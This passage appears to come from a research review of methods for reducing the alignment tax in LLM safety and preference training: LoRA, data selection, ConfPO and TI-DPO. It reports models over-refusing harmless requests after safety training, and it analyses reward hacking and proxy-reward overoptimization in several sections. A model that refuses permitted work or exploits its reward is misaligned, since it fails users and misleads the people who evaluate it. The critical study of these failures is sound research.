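In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion using the same Llama and Qwen models and a Mistral model. They trained the models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe responses, without any general data. The table shows their results for Llama with SFT. WildJailbreak measures how often harmful prompts succeed, so lower is better.

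| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | WildJailbreak success | MMLU | MATH-500 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.3% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| SFT, all parameters | 0.05% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| SFT, LoRA | 0.45% | 53.5% | 45.6% |

LoRA made the model almost as resistant to jailbreaks as training all the parameters did, while avoiding nearly all the alignment tax. This is strong evidence that restricting training reduces the tax, because the two models learned the new behaviour about equally well. With DPO, LoRA preserved MMLU scores just as well but improved safety less. Jailbreaks succeeded 11.2% of the time, compared with 6.5% after training all the parameters.

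The two papers' results differ more for full fine-tuning than for LoRA. LoRA with SFT lowered Llama's MMLU score by 2.0 points in Sun and colleagues' experiments and by 1.0 point in Mou and colleagues'. Full fine-tuning, which trains all the parameters, lowered it by 1.1 points in Sun and colleagues' experiments and by 45.1 points in Mou and colleagues'. LoRA looks much better in the latter mainly because full fine-tuning went badly wrong there.

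Mou and colleagues inspected the damaged models' answers and found that the models often refused harmless requests. Much of the alignment tax in these runs may therefore have come from excessive refusals, and a small amount of further training might have removed it.

They explain LoRA's success by the geometry of the weights. Their measurements suggest that the low-rank safety update lies largely at right angles to the main directions of the original weight matrices. But the earlier experiments with PLATE suggest that retention depends on whether an update acts on the internal signals that old inputs produce. An update could avoid the main directions of the weights and still act on those signals.

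### Safety training for reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, often become less safe as they learn to reason. Later safety training can damage their reasoning, a form of the alignment tax that researchers call the safety tax. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) tested whether LoRA could avoid this tax.

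They started with two Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 8 billion, all of which had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They trained each model on harmful requests paired with refusals. By default, they used rank-1 LoRA in the feed-forward layers only. They measured safety on 310 harmful requests and reasoning on tests of mathematics, science and programming.

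The researchers saved a version of the model after every pass through the training data and compared the best combinations of safety and reasoning that each method reached, so that a method would not look better just because it had learned less. LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did. Reasoning scores stayed close to those before safety training, with small losses in a few cases, such as programming with the 14-billion-parameter model. The tests did not include jailbreaks.

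For the 14-billion-parameter model, rank 1 did as well as or better than higher ranks. Training only layers 17–32 of the 48 worked better than training 16 early or 16 late layers, and nearly as well as training all 48. Within the feed-forward layers, training only the matrix that expands the internal signal (the up-projection) was enough. Earlier research found that a single direction in a model's internal signals can control much of its refusal behaviour, which may explain why such a small change is sufficient.

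Xue and Mirzasoleiman also analysed a simple linear model that learns a base task and then a new one. The two tasks depend on different directions in the input, but the new task's inputs contain random noise along the base task's directions. This noise doesn't help predict the new labels, so full fine-tuning eventually reduces the weights along those directions to zero and erases the base task. LoRA can change only a limited number of directions, and it first changes those that most lower the new task's loss.

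If LoRA's rank is r and the new task needs rank r_new, the theory gives this bound whenever r is at least r_new:

base-task loss ≤ C × (r − r_new) / D + a small error

C is the average squared size of the base task's labels. D measures how evenly the base task is spread over directions. It equals the sum of the squared singular values of the task's weight matrix divided by the largest squared singular value. If the rank is 3 higher than necessary and D = 118.5, the bound is about 0.03C, so the model keeps almost all of the base task. With D = 15.5, the bound is 0.19C. With D = 1.2, it is 2.5C, which is too large to guarantee anything.

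This predicts that LoRA should work best when the new behaviour is simple and the old ability is complex. The researchers suggest that refusals and reasoning fit this description. When they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-following model, on refusals, LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off. They attribute this to instruction following being simpler than reasoning.

That explanation is uncertain. The model was also much smaller than the reasoning models, and the researchers used different tests of ability. Mou and colleagues found that LoRA preserved the abilities of ordinary instruction-following models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The theory also assumes that training converges and that the two tasks use perpendicular directions, so it doesn't cover cases where safety and an old ability need the same directions.

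### How much of the tax comes from the data

A different way to reduce the tax is to leave training unrestricted and change the examples. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, developed a method called BALIGN that selects preference pairs before DPO. It gives each pair a risk score based on three properties:

- **The reference model's existing preference.** This is the average log-probability per token of the winning response minus that of the losing one. If it is strongly positive, the model already prefers the winner and has little to learn. If it is strongly negative, training has to overturn a firm preference, which may require large changes.
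- **The difference in length.** DPO adds up log-ratios over all the tokens in a response, so a large difference in length can dominate the comparison.
- **Similarity to general data.** This compares the words in the prompt and winning response with those in general benchmarks, using TF-IDF.

BALIGN scales these scores to the same range, adds them with an adjustable weight on similarity, and keeps the pairs with the lowest totals.

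For each property, Kim and colleagues sorted a preference dataset into fifths and trained Llama separately on each one. When they sorted by the reference model's preference, the tax rose from 0.08 points in the lowest-risk fifth to 3.48 in the highest. When they sorted by length, it rose from 0.38 to 2.19, though not steadily. Similarity to general data made little difference to the tax, although the researchers argued that examples with shared vocabulary should interfere more with old abilities. However, Llama learned worst from the most similar examples.

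They then compared BALIGN's chosen 5% of the data with a random 5% and with the full dataset. The tax is the average drop in score on five general benchmarks. The gain is the increase in the share of held-out pairs for which the model gives the winner a higher probability than the loser. Both are in percentage points.

| Model and preference data | All data: tax / gain | Random 5%: tax / gain | BALIGN's 5%: tax / gain |
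|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 5.35 / 3.76 | 2.09 / 3.16 | 0.86 / 4.61 |
| Llama, harmlessness | 5.42 / 8.67 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 0.93 / 10.82 |
| Qwen, helpfulness | 2.31 / 3.33 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 0.38 / 3.39 |
| Qwen, harmlessness | 1.49 / 8.06 | 0.70 / 3.46 | 0.13 / 8.37 |

Using less data explains most of the reduction in the tax. The random sample alone achieved 97% of BALIGN's reduction for harmlessness on Llama, and 58–73% in the other three cases. Every run made three passes through its data, so training on 5% of the helpfulness pairs took about 50 steps, compared with about 1,000 for all of them. BALIGN mainly adds better learning from those few steps. In all four cases, it gained more than training on the full dataset did, while the random sample gained less.

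The gain is a limited measure of alignment because it is based on how the model ranks existing responses, and the researchers did not judge the responses the models wrote. Even with BALIGN, Llama ranked only 56.1% of the harmlessness pairs correctly.

OGS, one of the methods in the comparison, is similar to OGPSA, but instead of removing part of each gradient, it selects training examples whose gradients are already perpendicular to a gradient for general abilities. OGS had a lower tax than the random sample on helpfulness, with both models, but a higher tax on harmlessness. If interference between gradients were the main cause of the tax, OGS should have beaten random selection more consistently. The test isn't decisive, because OGS was designed for supervised fine-tuning and Kim and colleagues used only the winning responses to compute its scores.

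The choice of data also matters in the reverse situation, where a model that is already safe learns a new task. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two such models on 3,000 harmless examples from a set of 15,000. Before training, harmful prompts succeeded 2.1% of the time with Qwen and 3.2% with Llama. The success rates afterwards depended on the size of the examples' gradients:

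| Examples used | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Gradients near the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |

The examples with the largest gradients were often questions with very short answers, which differ sharply from the long answers that aligned models usually give. Capping the size of their gradients did not solve the problem, which suggests that the content of the examples matters as well as the size of the updates. Training on the examples with the smallest gradients protected safety even better, but performance on the new tasks was 0.8–1.9 points lower than with examples whose gradients were near the median.

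These results don't rule out interference in the parameters. The data determine the gradients, so removing a harmful example could prevent the same damage as removing the harmful part of its gradient. But the results do mean that a method like OGPSA should be compared with ordinary training on fewer or better-chosen examples. Sun and colleagues used the same 10,000 safety examples for ordinary training and OGPSA, so their results don't show how much of the alignment tax could have been avoided by changing the examples alone.

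### A simpler way to protect old behaviour

In *Selective Generalization* (2025), Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways to preserve a model's alignment while it learned something new. These included gradient projection, adding alignment examples to the training data, a KL penalty measured on a small set of alignment examples, and two variants of LoRA. O-LoRA keeps the adapters for different tasks perpendicular to each other. Safe LoRA adjusts an adapter using the difference between the weights of an aligned model and its unaligned base model.

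The first experiment trained Qwen3-8B to give bad medical advice and used about 300 alignment examples to try to keep its answers to other questions aligned. The second trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. Some training prompts included a proposed answer, which was always correct, so the model always agreed with it. The model became better at mathematics but began to agree with wrong answers, including on questions about capital cities and medicine.

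Every method involved a trade-off between learning the task and staying aligned. The KL penalty did better than the more sophisticated methods, and O-LoRA was ineffective. Results varied little between runs for medical advice but a lot for the mathematics task. The protection was also narrow, since in the mathematics experiment only alignment examples about greatest common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers to greatest common divisor problems.

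The KL penalty's success fits the earlier finding that a KL penalty on replayed old text prevented forgetting better than training on that text again. Sun and colleagues did not compare OGPSA with a KL penalty on the same 400 reference examples, so we don't know whether projecting the gradient works better than this simpler method.

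## Training only on low-confidence tokens

The experiments on OGPSA, LoRA and similar methods mostly measured which abilities a model kept, not whether it exploited its reward less. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports that computing the preference-training loss on only the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability produces better responses and reduces overoptimization of the reward.

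### Why choose the least predictable tokens

ConfPO modifies SimPO, which scores a response by the average log-probability of its tokens. Every token has the same weight in that average, but some influence training much more than others. Yoon and colleagues computed the gradient of each token's log-probability in a sample of responses and found that most gradients were small and a few were very large.

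Computing a separate gradient for every token would make training far too slow, so the researchers used the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the token, as a signal that is faster to compute. Less probable tokens had larger gradients throughout training, in both winning and losing responses.

This follows largely from how language models produce probabilities. A model gives each possible next token a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. If the token that comes next has probability π, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its own raw score is 1 − π. That gradient is 0.05 for a token with a probability of 0.95 and 0.80 for one with a probability of 0.20, or 16 times as large. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) extended this to the rest of the network in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*. They proved that the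 size of the gradient a single token contributes at any layer lies between two multiples of 1 − π, provided there are limits on how much each layer can stretch or shrink signals.

A token with a large gradient changes the model a lot, but the change may have nothing to do with preferences. Unusual surnames and typing errors, for example, are also hard to predict. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, low confidence does identify something relevant. The task is to put five numbers in descending order and then give the first number in the new list. The losing response answers 1 instead of 99. The low-confidence tokens include this wrong answer but not the second digit of 22, which is easy to predict after the first.

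### The selection rule

For each response y, ConfPO first calculates the average probability of its tokens:

τ = (1/|y|) Σᵢ π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)

It keeps the tokens whose probability is at or below τ and scores the response on those alone:

r(x, y) = (β/|y_s|) Σ log π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎), summed over the kept tokens

Here |y_s| is the number of tokens kept. The rest of the loss is the same as SimPO's, including the margin γ.

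SimPO already computes all these probabilities, so the selection needs no second model and almost no extra computation.

Suppose a response has five tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.20, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.85. Their mean is 0.66, so ConfPO keeps the second and fourth tokens, which fall below it. SimPO would score the response on the average log-probability of all five tokens, −0.57, while ConfPO uses the average for the two it keeps, −1.26. The other three tokens remain in the context but don't count towards the score.

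Each kept token now counts for half of the average instead of a fifth. Yoon and colleagues partly offset this by using a smaller β. For Llama-3-Base, they set β to 1.0 and kept 40–49% of the tokens, so each kept token in a response of n tokens had a coefficient of about 2.0/n to 2.5/n. SimPO gives every token about the same coefficient at its usual β of 2.0 to 2.5. For this model, ConfPO therefore drops the confident tokens from SimPO but gives the uncertain ones little or no extra weight.

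The selection also changes as the policy changes. If training raises the fourth token's probability from 0.40 to 0.75, the mean probability rises to 0.73 and ConfPO drops that token. Only the second token is left, so the average log-probability of the kept tokens falls from −1.26 to −1.61, even though the response as a whole has become more probable. In a winning response, ConfPO therefore stops training a token once the model is confident about it. In a losing response, training lowers the probabilities of the kept tokens, which tends to keep them below the mean, so ConfPO tends to continue training on them.

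A parameter mask or a rank cap limits how training can change the model to increase the proxy reward, but leaves the reward unchanged. ConfPO changes the proxy reward, and keeps changing it during training. If a ConfPO model exploits its reward less than a SimPO model does, the reason could be a better proxy rather than a more limited update.

### Benchmark results

Yoon and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B in two settings each. In the "base" setting, they started from models that had been fine-tuned on example conversations to follow instructions, then trained them on the preference dataset UltraFeedback. In the "instruct" setting, they started from chat models released by Mistral and Meta, and the preference pairs consisted of responses to UltraFeedback prompts, scored by the reward model PairRM.

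The researchers tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 questions, and on Arena-Hard, which has 500 problem-solving prompts. In both, a judge model compares each response with one from a fixed GPT-4 model. AlpacaEval 2 also has a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the model would win if its responses were not longer than its opponent's. Each cell below gives SimPO's result first and ConfPO's second.

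| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | Average response length on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 27.1 / 28.9 | 23.4 / 26.7 | 13.8 / 16.9 | 1,996 / 2,021 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 37.0 / 39.1 | 37.3 / 38.4 | 21.0 / 22.4 | 2,023 / 1,981 |
| Llama-3-Base | 27.0 / 28.3 | 25.7 / 32.7 | 21.1 / 23.8 | 1,901 / 2,885 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 48.8 / 49.1 | 44.4 / 45.0 | 32.6 / 32.8 | 1,795 / 1,817 |

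ConfPO has the higher win rate in all 12 comparisons, and this consistency is better evidence than any single gain because most of the gains are small. The length-controlled win rate rose by an average of 1.4 points, while each win rate has a standard deviation of 1.5–1.7 points. Some of this error cancels because both models answered the same questions, but the standard deviations don't include variation between training runs.

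The largest gain, on Llama-3-Base, is probably due in part to length. The raw win rate rose by 7.0 points but the length-controlled win rate by only 1.3, and ConfPO's responses were 52% longer than SimPO's. Judge models often favour longer answers, so ConfPO may have increased a form of reward exploitation there. It isn't clear why the responses were longer, since ConfPO still averages over the tokens it scores. Length can't explain the other results, because Mistral-Base gained 1.8 length-controlled points with responses of almost the same length, and Mistral-Instruct gained 2.1 with slightly shorter ones.

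The researchers' choice of settings also favours ConfPO. They searched over three values of β and six of γ for ConfPO but retrained SimPO with the settings from its original paper. They also tried several thresholds on AlpacaEval 2 and adopted the arithmetic mean because it scored best there. The alternatives, a fixed threshold of 0.6 and the geometric mean, gave length-controlled win rates of 27.2–28.2% on the two base models, all at least slightly higher than SimPO's. On Llama-3-Base, switching from the geometric to the arithmetic mean raised the raw win rate by 3.9 points but the length-controlled one by only 0.2. ConfPO's advantage therefore doesn't depend on one exact threshold, but the reported gains are probably a little too high.

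The Arena-Hard results are harder to assess because the reported confidence intervals contain mistakes. The appendix lists the same 95% interval for ConfPO on all four models, 15.1–18.0%, although its score on Llama-3-Instruct was 32.8%. It also lists the same response length for all four, so we can't check whether length affected these scores. SimPO's intervals for the two base models exclude its own scores but include ConfPO's. If those intervals came from the SimPO models that Meng and colleagues released, rather than the retrained ones, ConfPO's lead over the released models on Arena-Hard could be noise.

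The choice of judge affects scores much more than the choice between ConfPO and SimPO. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied SimPO to the same Llama-3-Base starting model. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, SimPO won 47.0% of its Arena-Hard comparisons, against 21.1% in the ConfPO paper. SimPO still beat DPO in both papers, so a change of judge can shift all the scores without changing their order. But it can also change whether preference training appears to help. *LSC-DPO* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to judge the Llama-3-Base models released with SimPO, and every preference-trained model it evaluated scored below the model it had started from. The paper did not test ConfPO, so we don't know whether ConfPO's small advantage over SimPO would hold with that judge.

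Yoon and colleagues also applied their rule to DPO, where it seemed to help more. The length-controlled win rate rose from 18.1% to 23.3% on Mistral-Base and from 25.4% to 29.4% on Llama-3-Base. But they trained the ConfPO versions themselves and took the DPO models from Meng and colleagues, so differences in the training set-up could explain some of the gain.

### Random tokens and confident tokens

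Using fewer tokens might help simply because it weakens the training. To test this, Yoon and colleagues selected the same share of tokens as ConfPO did, but at random.

| Tokens used | Mistral-Base, length-controlled (%) | Llama-3-Base, length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All (SimPO) | 27.1 | 27.0 |
| Random selection | 23.3 | 24.0 |
| Low-confidence (ConfPO) | 28.9 | 28.3 |

Random selection did worse than using every token, so ConfPO's gain can't come just from using fewer tokens. With the same β, a random selection gives roughly the same gradient on average as the full response, but with more noise. That noise may have caused the poor result, or the settings may not have suited random selection. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) later found almost no effect from excluding 50 randomly chosen entries in the model's vocabulary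 from DPO's score, though this would usually remove far fewer tokens than ConfPO does.

In the second control, Yoon and colleagues trained only on high-confidence tokens. The model reached high reward accuracy, meaning that it scored the preferred response above the rejected one in most training pairs, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 did not improve and sometimes fell. Training on low-confidence tokens also led to high reward accuracy, and it raised the win rate.

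This is an example of a proxy reward improving without better responses. The model could learn to separate preferred responses from rejected ones by adjusting the probabilities of predictable words and punctuation, which had little effect on the quality of its responses. High reward accuracy is therefore no evidence that a model trained with ConfPO, or any other token mask, has learned what people prefer.

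Researchers agree that low-probability tokens have a large influence on reinforcement learning, but disagree about whether training should concentrate on them. Yang and colleagues found that GRPO worked better when they reduced these tokens' influence. Their two methods for doing this, used together, improved a 3-billion-parameter model's performance on a set of logic puzzles by 46.2%. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), however, reports that leaving low-probability tokens out of training made reasoning worse.

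These results are compatible if low-probability tokens are necessary but can also outweigh the others. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) found that the tokens that dominate GRPO's gradient also depend on the age of the responses. Low-probability tokens dominate when the current policy has just written the responses. As training changes the policy, GRPO's limit on large probability changes excludes more of these tokens from the gradient, and high-probability tokens dominate instead. ConfPO has no such limit and learns from fixed preference pairs, so neither recommendation from reinforcement learning applies to it directly.

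### The evidence on overoptimization

The claim that ConfPO reduces overoptimization rests on two plots, one for Mistral-Base and one for Llama-3-Base. Each point is a model trained with different settings, with the square of its KL divergence from the starting model on the horizontal axis and how well it satisfied preferences on the vertical axis. ConfPO's curve is above SimPO's in both plots. Yoon and colleagues conclude that ConfPO uses its KL budget more efficiently because it uses none of it on tokens that matter little.

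ConfPO can have a higher win rate than SimPO at every level of KL divergence without reducing overoptimization. Suppose SimPO's win rates at three increasing levels of KL divergence are 20%, 27% and 24%, while ConfPO's are 22%, 29% and 26%. Both methods lose 3 points after the peak. To show that ConfPO reduces overoptimization, the researchers would need to show that its decline is smaller or starts later, at a comparable level of optimization. Gao and colleagues warned that the same KL divergence doesn't imply the same amount of optimization when the methods differ.

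Varying the settings also makes the plots harder to interpret. Overoptimization happens as a model trains harder against its proxy reward, so the clearest test is to follow one run over time or change only the strength of the optimization. If the points also differ in γ or the learning rate, a model far to the right may do badly because of poor settings rather than overoptimization. The plots also don't show the proxy reward, so we can't tell whether it was still rising when the win rate fell.

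The win rate isn't the true reward either. Yoon and colleagues label it "human alignment", but GPT-4 Turbo made the judgments. Huang and colleagues report that GPT-4 also graded the responses in UltraFeedback, the preference data for both plots. If the two versions of GPT-4 share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, a model that learns the bias from the training data will also get a higher win rate. Exploitation could then look like improvement in the plots. This is especially concerning for Llama-3-Base, where ConfPO's responses became much longer.

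Published results give good reason to check SimPO for overoptimization. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025), SimPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from an early peak of about 37% to between 5% and 20%. Training with SimPO can also move a model far from its starting point. *ECHO* (2026) used the starting model to score a SimPO-trained model's responses. Their average negative log-probability per token rose from 1.35 to 3.86 nats, so the typical (geometric mean) token probability fell from about 26% to 2%. Measuring ConfPO the same way during training would show whether it slows this drift.

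Yoon and colleagues suggest that ConfPO prevents "meaningless divergence" by leaving unimportant tokens out of the loss. But the probabilities of those tokens can still change, because all tokens share the model's parameters. Yang and colleagues observed this effect in GRPO. When they updated a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model using only tokens with probabilities below 0.25, the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 changed more than when they trained on the high-probability tokens directly.

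Much of this spillover went in the wrong direction. After an ordinary GRPO step, slightly fewer than half of the rewarded tokens with probabilities above 0.75 had become more likely, although the update should have made them all more likely. Preference training might behave differently, but these results are a reason to doubt that ConfPO reduces KL divergence in the way its developers suggest. Measuring drift separately on the tokens ConfPO keeps and those it drops would test this.

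Concentrating training on the most influential tokens could even make reward hacking easier. Huang and colleagues argue that these tokens are especially open to it because they account for so much of the reward. They therefore recommend a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model there, but ConfPO, like SimPO, has no such penalty. Their claim is an argument rather than an experimental result, and the ConfPO plots can't show whether it is right. In discussing limitations, Yoon and colleagues call for further work on how ConfPO affects overoptimization.

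### No tests of other abilities

Yoon and colleagues reported results only on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and ConfPO raised every model's scores on both. These benchmarks test instruction following, the skill the training aims to improve. They reported no scores for other abilities, such as general knowledge or mathematics, so the paper provides no evidence on whether ConfPO changes the alignment tax.

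We can't infer the missing results from the win rates. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, the DPO model with the highest AlpacaEval 2 win rate scored 1.5% lower on general-ability tests than a model trained with the paper's own method. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) used Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was also in the ConfPO experiments. DPO lowered that model's score on the MT-Bench mathematics questions by 1.75 points and SimPO lowered it by 0.95, with a judge model scoring answers out of 10.

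Preference training can also raise benchmark scores. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), SimPO raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average score by 5.2 points on a set of benchmarks that included MMLU and two mathematics tests. The model and preference data were different, so ConfPO could plausibly raise or lower scores.

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, an earlier paper on forgetting, found that much of the damage in supervised training came from tokens where the model confidently expected something else. The model gives these tokens a low probability, so ConfPO will usually keep them. It drops the tokens that the model already predicts well, which have small gradients and probably cause little damage. ConfPO may therefore train on fewer than half of the tokens but keep most of those that cause forgetting. *GAW-PO* (2026), a later study of token weighting, tested mathematics,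 reasoning, programming and question answering, and similar benchmarks could show whether this happens with ConfPO.

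## Does choosing the right tokens save the KL budget?

ConfPO's developers argued that ordinary preference training uses part of its KL budget on tokens that matter little, and that skipping those tokens leaves more for the rest. *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) formalized this argument as a theorem about TI-DPO, a method that multiplies each token's term in the DPO loss by an importance weight. According to the theorem, the best TI-DPO policy gets a higher true reward than the best DPO policy with the same total KL divergence.

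### The premises of the argument

The proof combines five claims:

1. The KL divergence of a response is the sum of the KL divergences at its tokens. We can therefore split the total K into a part spent on critical tokens and a part spent on the others.
2. The true reward depends only on the critical tokens, which are few. KL divergence spent on other tokens earns nothing.
3. DPO learns from whole responses and picks up chance correlations, so it spends at least some amount ε on tokens that aren't critical.
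4. TI-DPO's weights are close to zero on those tokens, so the policy stays at the reference model there and wastes almost nothing.
5. The best achievable true reward is f(KL spent on critical tokens), where f always increases but by less and less.

TI-DPO can then use all of K on critical tokens, while DPO can use at most K − ε. TI-DPO's advantage is at least f(K) − f(K − ε), which is positive. If f is the square root, K is 10 nats and ε is 4 nats, this minimum is 3.16 − 2.45 = 0.71.

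KL divergence does split over tokens exactly:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σₜ E[KL(π(·|x, y₍<ₜ₎) ‖ π_ref(·|x, y₍<ₜ₎))]

E averages over the beginnings of responses that the policy writes. A token's share of the total KL divergence doesn't show how much of the text it changes. Suppose a model starts its solutions with method A or method B, each half the time. Training raises A to 80% and changes nothing after that choice. The KL divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) = 0.19 nats, all of it at one token, although 30% of the solutions now use a different method from start to finish.

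The claim that only a few tokens determine the true reward is more doubtful. A program with one missing bracket fails, but brackets are usually easy to predict and few selection methods would mark them as critical. Tone and repetition depend on many tokens together.

It is also unclear how much KL divergence ordinary training wastes. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared the token probabilities of language models before and after reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The probabilities barely changed at most positions, even with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty. This suggests there may be little KL divergence to save, though small changes can add up. For example, 900 positions with 0.005 nats each total 4.5 nats, the same as 10 positions with 0.45 nats each. DPO might also behave differently, because it learns from fixed pairs of responses. Yang and colleagues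 did not measure how DPO's KL divergence divides between critical and other tokens.

### How TI-DPO finds important tokens

TI-DPO takes the highest raw score the model gives to any candidate for the response's last token. It then measures how sensitive that score is to each earlier token's embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the network. It mixes this gradient score with a bell curve centred on the middle of the response, which is meant to offset models' tendency to neglect the middle of a text:

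weight = λ × gradient score + (1 − λ) × bell curve

Neither part uses the preference label or a reward. A token can strongly affect the model's predictions at the end of a response without affecting the response's quality.

The bell curve also conflicts with the assumption that unimportant tokens have weights near zero. Its standard deviation is a quarter of the response's length, so at the two ends it is 14% of its peak. If the bell curve and the gradient scores each sum to one over the response and λ is 0.5, a token in the middle receives at least 84% of the average weight, even with a gradient score of zero. As with token masks, even a zero weight would not keep a token's probability from changing.

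In an example from the paper, a user with a headache asks what to do. The preferred response recommends seeking medical attention promptly, and "promptly" has a weight of 1.00, while the next word, "and", has a weight of 0.03. These are presumably the gradient scores alone, since neighbouring words have almost the same place on the bell curve. The weights look sensible here, but if the annotators always favoured advice to see a doctor, even for trivial complaints, the proxy would be wrong on these same words, and concentrating training on them would teach the model to send everyone to a doctor.

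The proof doesn't account for this possibility because it assumes the proxy's errors occur on unimportant tokens. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues that when training has only one reward for a whole response, a few tokens with a large influence on the reward model can dominate the updates, which increases the risk of reward hacking. The argument is theoretical, but it implies that the most influential tokens could be the most dangerous.

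The experiments show that the weights can help, though not for the reason given in the theorem. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the average of six ability scores was 60.7 with TI-DPO, 56.6 with equal weights and 55.2 with random weights. TI-DPO also has a second loss, which the theorem doesn't cover. This loss pulls newly generated responses toward the preferred response and away from the rejected one, and removing it lowered the average to about 58.

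Huang and colleagues retested TI-DPO on two 8-billion-parameter Llama models and found almost no benefit. On the instruction-tuned model, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 33.6% before training, 35.4% after TI-DPO and 49.0% after ordinary DPO. The settings may partly explain the small gain. TI-DPO's weights sum to about one instead of the response length, which greatly weakens the training signal unless β is larger. Huang and colleagues took their DPO settings from an earlier search that did not include TI-DPO.

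### Efficiency alone does not raise the peak

The theorem also rules out overoptimization by assuming that true reward always rises as the policy uses more KL divergence on critical tokens. This assumption holds for the best policy at each KL budget, since a policy with a larger budget doesn't have to use all of it. But a policy trained on a flawed proxy isn't the best policy for its budget, and Gao and colleagues found that its true reward rises and then falls as KL divergence grows.

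To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the true reward is d(1 − 0.1d), where d is the square root of the useful KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found this shape for best-of-n sampling. One training method uses all its KL divergence usefully, while another wastes 40% on tokens that affect neither the proxy nor the true reward.

| Total KL divergence (nats) | True reward, efficient method | True reward, wasteful method |
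|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.37 | 2.10 |
| 25 | 2.50 | 2.37 |
| 42 | 2.28 | 2.50 |
| 60 | 1.75 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 1.75 |

Both methods peak at 2.5, the efficient one at 25 nats and the wasteful one at about 42 (25/0.6). Beyond about 32 nats, the efficient method does worse because it also exploits the proxy's errors more efficiently. At 60 nats, it scores 1.75 and the wasteful method scores 2.40, so its advantage is −0.65, although the theorem guarantees a positive one.

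A developer who stops at the peak gets the same true reward either way. Lower KL divergence could still reduce the alignment tax if the avoided drift would have damaged old abilities, but KL divergence on the training prompts does not reliably indicate that damage.

To show that a method reduces overoptimization, researchers would need to show that it raises the peak, not just that it reaches the peak earlier. In this example, changing the 0.1 in the formula to 0.08 raises the peak to 3.1 and moves it to 39 nats. Token selection could have this effect if it removed tokens on which the proxy is often wrong, but the gain would come from a better proxy, not from using less KL divergence.

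*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) separates these two kinds of improvement for a method that periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. Taking more steps between replacements gave a better trade-off between KL divergence and gold reward, but only "perhaps" a better final reward.

### Should important tokens have more freedom or less?

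Researchers had adjusted KL divergence token by token before TI-DPO. TDPO (2024) added per-token KL terms to the DPO loss. SparsePO (2024) learned masks that weight each token's contribution to the KL term. SePO (2025) trained an extra model with DPO on part of the data and selected tokens by comparing that model's probabilities with the reference model's.

Two methods from 2026 give opposite advice about the important tokens. Huang and colleagues, as mentioned earlier, want a stricter KL penalty on them to prevent reward hacking. Their policy maximizes

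E[r(x, y) − β Σₜ wₜ log(π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎))]

The weights wₜ average one over a response, so a token with a weight of 2 gets twice the usual penalty. To find the weights, the method, AttentionPO, prompts the reference model to choose the better of the two responses and records how much attention each token receives as the model answers. It does this with the responses in both orders and averages the results.

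In Se-DPO, by contrast, Zhao and colleagues aim to loosen the penalty on important tokens by giving them more credit. A token's credit is cₜ = β/βₜ, where βₜ is the token's own penalty. During training, a small neural network sets each credit from the size of the token's implied reward, |r̂ₜ|, and the reference model's uncertainty at that position.

Despite this disagreement, both methods use a loss of the same form:

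L = −E[log σ(Σₜ wₜr̂ₜ for the winner − Σₜ wₜr̂ₜ for the loser)]

In Se-DPO, wₜ is the credit cₜ. As before, r̂ₜ is β times the token's log-ratio. Given the same weights wₜ, the two methods would train the model identically.

Se-DPO defines credit as β/βₜ, which seems to be inverted. Its derivation starts from a separate penalty βₜ at each position, which gives a reward of βₜ log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the context. Putting that reward into the loss gives each token a weight of βₜ/β, so a larger weight corresponds to a stricter penalty, as Huang and colleagues describe.

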